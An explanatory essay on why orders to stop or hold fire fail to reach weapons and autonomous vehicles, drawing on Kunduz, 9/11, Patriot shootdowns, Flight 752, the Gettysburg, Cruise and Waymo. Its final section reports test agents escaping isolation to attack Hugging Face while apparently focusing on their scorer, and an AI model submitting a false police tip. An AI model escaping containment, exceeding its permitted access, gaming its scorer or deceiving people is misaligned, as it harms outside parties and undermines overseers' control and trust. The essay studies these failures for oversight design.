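MSF also disputes the length of the attack, which it put at more than an hour, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack On MSF Hospital A 'Tragic But Avoidable Accident,' Pentagon Finds*. The aircraft's recordings support the shorter figure, but they are the military's own evidence, which is one reason MSF wanted someone else to examine them.

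### Casualties, objections and reforms

The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its own staff. The 2016 summary lists 229 "other claims" in addition to those 42 deaths, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Mistaken Kunduz Airstrike Results in Greater Focus, Official Says* gives 229 as the number of wounded. The American figures are based mainly on what MSF reported, and U.S. Central Command said nobody had verified them independently.

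Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary penalties such as reprimands and removal from command. RFE/RL (2016) reported that none faced a court martial and that the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, had called for one in November 2015. He said nobody could dismiss the destruction of a working hospital as individual error, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Rebuffs Calls for International Investigation*.

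When the full report came out, Doctors Without Borders (2016) published a list of questions, including who would have been responsible for calling off an aircraft that had lost its essential communications over a crowded city, and why that person didn't do it. The investigation describes what each officer did, but it doesn't identify any officer responsible for calling off the aircraft.

The reforms deal better with the period before an attack. Aircraft now take off with the no-strike list on board, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), so a crew depends less on messages in flight. Officials verified the coordinates of MSF's and similar sites. More than 9,000 people received extra training on the rules for using force, though that number doesn't show whether the training worked. The investigators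 also wanted each command to have a communications plan with a main channel and three fallbacks.

Only one published measure clearly shortens the route of a warning during an attack. MSF's leaders received contact details for the American command centre in Afghanistan. That should help a caller reach the command centre, but the person who answers still has to find the aircraft and have the authority to stop it. The public list of reforms doesn't specify who must call a cease-fire, or how quickly, when a protected site reports that it is under attack. The revised tactical directive may specify this, but it is classified.

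### The air defence response on 11 September 2001

Fourteen years earlier, American air defenders had to get an attack order out in time. Hijackers had seized four airliners, and the military could stop one in flight only by shooting it down. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed the response in its 2004 final report.

Under the rules, a controller who suspected a hijacking told his supervisors, who told the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation authority. A coordinator there asked the Pentagon's command centre for fighters. The command centre sought approval from the defense secretary's office, and the order then went through NORAD, the air defence command for North America, to a regional sector and on to an air base. Those who wrote the rules assumed there would be time for these steps.

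| Flight | When the north-eastern air defence sector heard | When it crashed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:38 | 8:47 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:34, as missing, with no mention of a hijacking | 9:38 | 4 minutes |
| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None, since it had already crashed |

On September 11, 2001, the military's longest warning of a hijacking came from Boston air traffic controllers, who skipped the prescribed reporting route and called the air defense sector directly. The sector's battle commander phoned his superior, who told him to launch two fighters and get authorization later. But nobody could give the pilots a location for American 11, and it hit the World Trade Center before they took off. The pilots then flew to military airspace off Long Island and waited.

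At 9:21 Boston passed on a mistaken report that American 11, which had crashed 34 minutes earlier, was still flying and heading for Washington. The sector launched more fighters from Langley, in Virginia, to place them between the reported plane and the capital. They flew east over the Atlantic instead of north because their launch order gave neither the target's location nor its distance, and a standard flight plan for quick departures from the base directed them out to sea. The lead pilot and the local controller assumed that the flight plan replaced the order. When American 77 struck the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away. Nobody had told the pilots about hijacked airliners, and when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he thought that a missile had got through from the sea.

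No one at FAA headquarters asked the military for help with United 93 before it crashed. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's command centre whether anyone had called for fighters, and offered to ring a nearby base. The command centre told them that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 it raised the question with FAA headquarters, where the official on the line didn't know and said that everybody had just left the room. The plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers fought back.

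Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down a hijacked airliner between 10:10 and 10:15. The authorisation reached the sector at 10:31 through NORAD's internal chat system. Officers there didn't pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they weren't sure how the pilots would or should act on it. The pilots still had orders to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told the defense secretary he understood that the pilots had already brought down a couple of aircraft.

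The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had flown on. Even if the sector had forwarded the authorisation instantly, it would have arrived at least eight minutes too late. NORAD officials maintained that their pilots would have intercepted the airliner, but the Commission doubted it.

For a time, two groups of fighters guarded Washington under different rules. The second group, which did have permission to shoot, began taking off at 10:38 from Andrews, an air base just outside the city. Its instructions came through the Secret Service and not the military chain of command. The president and vice president told the Commission that they hadn't known about these aircraft.

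### Four relay faults, and what autonomy would change

The same four faults appear in both cases, although one order was to stop an attack and the other to begin one.

| Fault | Kunduz | 11 September | If the weapon were autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | MSF reached officers who didn't know which aircraft was firing | Cleveland's request went to officials who couldn't launch fighters | Remains |
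| Serial relays | The cease-fire went through the ground commander and his controller | Requests climbed one hierarchy and orders came down another | Remains, and matters more |
| No shared picture | The headquarters was watching a prison | The sector was chasing an airliner that had already crashed | Better while the data link works, worse when it fails |
| Order stops short of the unit | The headquarters spoke to the crew but never told it to cease fire | The sector withheld the authorisation from the pilots | Software could remove it, at some risk |

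The hour before the first shot at Kunduz is a good argument for automation. A weapon that compared every target with a stored no-strike list would have rejected the hospital without radio contact. Software that followed the coordinates would also have switched to the intelligence compound once the aircraft was close enough to aim properly, whereas the crew kept to their first impression. But a weapon that matched buildings against a description could have made the same mistake as the crew, because the hospital fitted the description.

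The list protects only the sites on it. MSF had reported four sites in Kunduz, but on the night of the strike the list included only the hospital. Officials added the other three on 23 October. Hitting the right coordinates would not have made the attack lawful, because the investigators found that neither commander had reasonable grounds to treat the intelligence compound as a military target. A machine that carried out its orders without checking them would have destroyed the compound. The crew's questions didn't prevent the strike, but they gave the people on the ground several chances to reconsider.

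Once firing has begun, the most useful thing an autonomous weapon could do is report its position and target continuously. The task force spent much of its 19 minutes trying to find out who was hitting the hospital, and a map of every weapon and its aim point could have shown them in seconds. But the gunship's data link had failed, although the crew could still receive a cease-fire order by voice. An uncrewed aircraft with a failed data link might be unable to report its target or receive the order, and would fall back on its lost-link behaviour.

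Even if headquarters had seen what was happening sooner, the hospital's staff would still have had to find a phone number, persuade a stranger and wait while he looked for the weapon's operator. If several units were flying drones over the same city, he might have to try each of them. A call that came 11 minutes after the first explosion, as in Kunduz, would be too late to stop a single munition, but it could save the remaining targets of a series if the person who answered had the authority to suspend all the munitions.

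Software could also deliver an order straight to the weapon, so that no officer in between could hold it back. That would clearly help with a cease-fire, but the events of 11 September suggest it could be dangerous with an order to shoot. At about 10:30 the White House shelter received word of another hijacked aircraft a few miles from Washington, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot down the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

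## Air defence, where operators have seconds

The gunship crew at Kunduz watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing. A crew defending a base or a ship against a missile may have less than one minute, because the missile is flying towards them. Armed forces therefore automated much of this work decades ago, and the accidents that followed are some of the best evidence of how well people supervise a weapon that can fire by itself.

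### From a radar echo to a launch

Much of that evidence concerns Patriot, which the U.S. Army has used since 1984 against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which the crew controls them. When the radar detects an object, the software joins successive echoes into a *track*, a running record of the object's position and heading. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the software then classifies the track using its speed, trajectory, altitude and the result of an electronic identity check. These criteria should distinguish aircraft from ballistic missiles and from *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own.

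In *semi-automatic* mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in *automatic* mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, draws on his more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it at the Army's research laboratory. His main complaint about automatic mode is that once it is on, operators have few chances to influence what the computer attacks.

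Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost any mistaken shot would have been acceptable. Patriot works much lower, in the same airspace as friendly jets and airliners, and Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army's original guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to direct each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, Patriot's apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode.

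The identity check is called *identification friend or foe*, or IFF. The battery transmits a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. In Iraq in 2003, the coalition used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence doesn't prove that it is an enemy. The aircraft could also be an airliner, its transponder could be broken, or the battery could have used the wrong code.

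Captain Ben Martinez, who commanded a Patriot battery, told FlightGlobal that crews weren't allowed to attack an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF had failed. That rule protects friendly pilots only if the software classifies their plane as an aircraft.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed both crew members. The jet was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They checked its IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

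The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. Programmers had based the Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile on types used worldwide, so it was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the Mode 1 codes, though a transponder without power couldn't have answered in that mode anyway. The planners of the jets' route home had not accounted for the Patriot positions.

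The crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its usual links to other units. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

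Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the jet's destruction. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The crew might have got one question through the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. Even without an answer, waiting might have saved the jet, because the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

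U.S. Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes.

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units switched their launchers to standby so that commanders could take a second look before any launch. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its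 flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

Headquarters was in contact with the batteries this time, and its order caused the launch. The standby setting was a poor safeguard because it stopped the launchers but left the automatic mode running, so anyone who took the launchers off standby also fired the weapon, whether or not they knew it.

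An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since he doubts that anyone at the controls knew the interceptor was flying towards a jet. A military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries, according to a December 2004 Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold them responsible. The crews could abort an interceptor in flight, but that helps only if someone keeps checking for a reason to do so, and they had learned to trust the track on the screen.

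### Crews who knew the drill

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They concluded that the cause lay mostly in decisions that the Army and its contractors had made years earlier.

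As engineers automated more of Patriot, they left crews the tasks the software couldn't handle. Nobody worked out what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to teach them. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified tracks, but this didn't reach the training courses, and crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Crews practised fixed sequences of actions, and examiners passed them if they performed the sequences correctly. This is reasonable preparation for setting up a launcher, which is done much the same way each time, but not for judging a track that the software has got wrong. A crew could be certified without ever having had to question what the screen showed. Crews also learned from their unit's culture to react quickly, engage early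 and trust the system without question. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in the posts that controlled firing. Its inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

Hawley blames *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. He says an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode it is in. On that view, the switch to semi-automatic mode changes little if the operator approves every shot the computer recommends.

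Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in concluding that the accidents were predictable. He also relied on interviews and documents, so he can't measure how much each cause contributed. But the British board separately criticised training that taught crews to trust Patriot and gave little attention to false alarms. The U.S. Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

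The Army responded with new software, more oversight of firing decisions and lessons on how to question a classification. It also tried out a larger control centre at battalion level, because it accepted that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too common in a 2006 test of the new arrangement. The crews had attended the planned training events but had not reached the performance targets. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as scripted, and that the Army moved people on before they became truly proficient.

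Hawley thinks people are so bad at watching a reliable machine for a rare error that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it well, so better training is only part of his answer.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces, and it was expecting retaliation. The weapon was an SA-15, a mobile launcher with its own radar, and by Iran's account a person chose to fire it.

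Iran denied responsibility for three days. In July, its civil aviation authority blamed a misaligned battery, a failure of communication and an unauthorised launch, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*. Iran's final report in March 2021 repeated that explanation. The operator had set up the launcher with its direction indicator 105 degrees off north. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, to the southeast, but on his screen it seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. He took it for a cruise missile.

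The times below come from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which relies on Iranian reports for most of them.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:55 | The airliner receives clearance to start its engines, after the tower has asked the military |
| 06:12 | It takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator probably mistakes it for a cruise missile |
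| 06:14:19 | He tries to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message doesn't get through |
| 06:14:39 | Having had no answer, he fires |
| 06:14:56 | The first missile explodes |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner crashes |

Revolutionary Guard procedure required the operator to have the centre verify the target and approve the shot, so he should not have fired when his call went unanswered. He waited 20 seconds and fired anyway. If Iran's account is right, nothing in the launcher enforced the rule. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the general in charge of the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the timeline shows 43 seconds between the mistake and the launch. Another 30 seconds passed between the two missiles, and a working line to the centre could have prevented at least the second.

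Twenty minutes before the first missile launch, the military had cleared the flight to start its engines, so it already had the information that would have saved the aircraft. Canada's investigators found no sign that the airliner left its approved route or that its take-off was unusual.

The Canadians accept that the operator probably made the mistakes Iran describes, and they know of nothing that contradicts the claim that he fired without approval. They object that Iran's explanation ends with his mistakes. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that day, eight of them after Iran attacked the bases. If the operator followed the procedure and asked about them, his superiors had several chances to notice that his bearings were wrong. Iran says it moved the launcher at 04:54 and kept it on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. The Canadians doubt that it was on standby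 for that long, because a unit on the highest alert would normally start operating as soon as it was in position. Even if the move caused the misalignment, four other airliners took off between the move and flight 752's departure.

The Canadian team couldn't confirm that the operator tried to call the coordination centre. Hajizadeh had suggested that jamming or a clogged network cut the operator off. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the network or the people at the other end were overloaded. The team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* adds that an SA-15 in good condition and used properly should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. The operator's training is therefore relevant, but Iran has published nothing substantial about it.

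Canada is not a neutral investigator, since 55 of the dead were its citizens. It also had no access to the launcher or its crew, and it used classified information that outsiders can't check. But its central criticism depends mainly on Iran's own timetable and the list of departures.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom accuse Iran of breaking the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash. Iran appeals court decision to consider case* reports that Iran maintains its forces shot down Flight PS752 "inadvertently and due to human error". Iran has appealed to the International Court of Justice against a decision in the dispute by the council of the UN's civil aviation agency, according to the court's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025). The four states filed their response in March 2026,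 according to PS752 Justice, the association of victims' families.

### The Gettysburg

On the night of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The jets belonged to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which the cruiser was helping to protect and which was conducting flight operations at the time. One missile destroyed a jet returning from a refuelling mission. Its two crew members ejected and were rescued, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. The other missile narrowly missed the second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

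The crew had mistaken the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Task & Purpose. The ship's captain decided to engage. The Navy's investigators called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they found the captain had little awareness of the situation and that his team in the ship's command centre couldn't help him regain it.

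The cruiser launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Anyone who realised the mistake after the first launch had well under two minutes, and perhaps only seconds, to prevent the second. After that, only an abort in flight could have protected the other jet. The third jet was safer because the crew had targeted it but not yet launched a missile, so they could still stop the attack by not firing.

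In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, weak cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. Some aircrews use a similar open stop authority, but in a ship's command centre a junior sailor may have to contradict the captain while everyone believes a missile is about to hit them. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes systemic problems and the strain of the Red Sea deployments on such teams.

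### Automatic fire or holding fire

The case for automatic fire is that a missile that gets through can also kill people. Of the Iraqi ballistic missiles fired in 2003, nine threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. A mass attack would leave operators even less time. If twenty missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, fourteen will not be fired at. Despite his criticism, Hawley considers automatic fire necessary in such an attack. He warns that operators can also fail by trusting the machine too little.

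The case for holding fire rests on how rare enemy missiles were compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in Iraq and nine ballistic missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two of the eleven engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Measured against all sorties, that is about one mistake in 20,000, which would look like excellent accuracy in a test.

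Suppose a human check would have caught half of the mistaken shots but taken so long that one real missile in ten got through. In Iraq, the check would have saved one aircraft and let through about one missile. In a war with 900 missiles and the same two mistakes, it would still have saved one aircraft but let through 90 missiles. Whether to require the check therefore depends on what is in the sky as well as on the accuracy of the software. The example favours automatic fire in one respect, because it assumes the same two mistakes even though a war with 900 missiles would confuse the radar more often.

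The Patriot accidents are strong evidence against relying on a rule that lets the machine fire by itself at missiles but requires approval for aircraft, because in both cases the software had classified an aircraft, or empty air, as a missile. It is safer to vary the rule with the circumstances. A battery that faces a single track in a quiet sky full of friendly jets can reasonably wait a few seconds, and that would probably have been enough to save the Tornado. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay might have killed the Patriot crew, which is why the doubt needed to justify holding fire is so high in self-defence. Sometimes holding fire adds no danger. Iraq fired another six missiles that Patriot crews left alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

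In the cases of Flight 752 and the *Gettysburg*, a person decided to fire and was wrong about what he saw, so neither case supports a simple preference for human approval. In Iraq, an American pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. An automatic SA-15 with the same false bearing might have fired on Flight 752 sooner, or not at all if its software had given more weight to the airliner's size and speed. Human approval protects people only when the person has information that the machine lacks. The operator near Tehran needed the list of departing flights, and the cruiser's captain needed to know where the carrier's jets were.

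According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a 2003 Army briefing on the Patriot accidents similarly recommended manual operation, reliable communications and safe areas for friendly aircraft, and urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control and safe corridors for returning jets, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

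Central control can delay a shot until it is too late. After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the approval process was never tested against one.

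Commanders can avoid some of these choices by keeping friendly and civilian aircraft away from weapons on high alert. Iran had about four hours between its attack on the bases and the departure of flight 752. Closing the airspace over Tehran in that time would have kept the airliner on the ground.

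## When those who see the harm are outside the chain of command

A city can't keep people away from driverless cars, because people and cars share the same streets. When a car goes wrong, the first person to notice may be a pedestrian, a police officer or a firefighter, but the company that runs the car controls it. Similarly, the hospital staff at Kunduz knew what was happening but had to persuade strangers to stop it.

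Unlike soldiers in different units, a firefighter and a taxi company's remote staff have no shared superior at any level, so the firefighter can't order them to do anything unless a law or permit provides for it.

### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). It hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

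Pulling over was meant as a safety measure. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the software either kept the car still after a collision or moved it out of traffic. The choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. Moving is sensible after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But Cruise acknowledged that the software classified this frontal collision as a side impact.

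Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the software also failed to detect where the woman was and got the car's own position wrong. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reports that these errors together made the car continue instead of making an emergency stop.

Cruise also had remote assistants who could see what was happening. According to interview notes quoted by The Autopian, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Neither halted it, and they probably didn't have time to. A car moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers six metres in about two seconds, and the software started the manoeuvre almost immediately. The company's own investigation reconstructed nearly everything else but couldn't establish exactly what the remote team saw, according to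 a May 2024 article in Fortune.

No arrangement of people and telephones would have been fast enough to save her from the dragging, but software that kept the car stationary by default would have prevented it. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that does this in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). A stationary car can still block a lane or delay an ambulance. But if moving a car with somebody underneath is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about 0.1 per cent.

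California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could stop the whole fleet, but it relied on Cruise for much of its information. Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but left out the dragging, according to Fortune (2024). The day after the crash, however, it shared a video with NHTSA and the San Francisco mayor's office. Within a month, regulators had accused Cruise of withholding important details, and the DMV had withdrawn the company's permits.

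Much of the account of what happened inside Cruise comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The report is useful for what Cruise's staff told each other and the regulators, but it isn't an independent inquiry.

### What California now requires

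In April 2026, California adopted rules that give emergency workers a formal way to reach autonomous vehicle companies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the main requirements. Some took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others.

| Situation | What the company must do | Time limit |
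|---|---|---|
| An emergency worker calls about a car | Answer over a two-way link | 30 seconds |
| A local emergency official closes an area to driverless cars | Direct its cars to leave and keep others out | 2 minutes |
| An emergency worker needs to move a car by hand | Provide access to a manual override | None stated |
| Emergency workers need to know how to handle the cars | Update its instructions for them | Every year |

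State law also calls for a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a voice device on each car, through which an officer beside the car can talk to a remote operator. Without the device, a firefighter might have to radio a dispatcher, who would look up the company's number, call, and describe a car they couldn't see.

The time limits are less strict than they look. The thirty-second limit applies only to answering the call, after which the remote operator must still understand the problem and act. The DMV also requires companies to "direct their fleets to leave" within two minutes, which could mean either that they must send the instruction by then or that the cars must be gone. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports the stricter version, that companies must clear the area in that time. A car stuck behind a fire engine might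 be unable to leave that quickly.

These limits suit a car that is blocking a fire station or stopped on a hose, where a minute's delay is bad but tolerable. They wouldn't have helped the woman under the Cruise taxi. When a car has stopped in the wrong place, the manual override may be more useful than the call, because the emergency worker can move the car without first convincing anyone.

The DMV's summary lists no powers for passers-by. Somebody who sees a person trapped under a driverless car can call the emergency services, but an emergency worker must then call the company, and the 30 seconds start only with that second call.

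The rules also allow the police to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. According to KTVU, companies must report incidents to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases marked for priority review. Reports that arrive days later can't stop a car, but the DMV can use them to decide when to restrict a fleet. It can limit how many cars operate, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather.

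### Waymo and the traffic break

On 5 November 2026, three cars operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers use their vehicles to hold back everyone behind them. On 11 November, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

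The ban covers passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, including those outside the DMV's jurisdiction. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and continued its driverless service on ordinary streets.

The officers running the traffic break had authority over every driver on the road, and they gave the order in the usual way, by putting their cars across the traffic. The order failed because the software didn't respond properly. A voice link would have helped little, because the company has 30 seconds to answer, and a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time. On a freeway, an officer can stop a driverless car in time only if the car responds correctly to what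 its sensors detect.

Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counted 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also favours Waymo over human drivers, though by a smaller margin than Waymo's own figures, which count injuries rather than crashes. Over roughly 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*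 (2026) reports that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the record from old miles may not reflect how the current fleet performs. It is also hard to judge freeway driving from the totals, because Waymo has carried passengers on California freeways only since November 2025, with a long interruption. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone still adds to the crash-free miles, even if a worker had to jump out of its way.

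The ban was therefore reasonable, even if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers overall. It left the better-tested street service alone, so city passengers lost nothing. Some freeway passengers will presumably travel with human drivers instead, and a few may crash, but nobody can yet work out how many.

The DMV seems to have had more trouble deciding when to let the cars back than when to stop them. After similar incidents in May, Waymo suspended freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering active construction zones. This time the restriction stays until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

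### An intruder without a number plate

A police officer can at least see whose car is causing a problem, but people harmed by a software agent acting over a network may have no idea who is running it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

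| Job | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Detected an intrusion | Traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later |
| Judging | Could tell that the activity was hostile, but not who was behind it | Knew what the agents were supposed to be doing |
| Stop authority | Over its own systems | Over the agents and the test |
| Carrying out the stop | Could shut the intruders out | Could shut the agents down |

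Hugging Face succeeded because it could do all five jobs itself, including passing on the order, and needed nobody's permission. Its security team used its own AI agents, which presumably helped it respond faster. But shutting out an intruder protects only the company that does it. If the intruding agents had turned to a less well-defended target, Hugging Face couldn't have stopped them, and it didn't know whom to warn.

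The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated afterwards and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and seemed to focus mainly on how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face, as an outsider, could hardly have guessed this, and a runaway test might have looked to it much like a criminal gang. But it could have ended the test with one phone call if it had known whom to call.

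OpenAI first described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal, but later investigations replaced that account. Even the company that ran the agents needed weeks to establish what they had done.

A smaller incident the same month took longer to come to light. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

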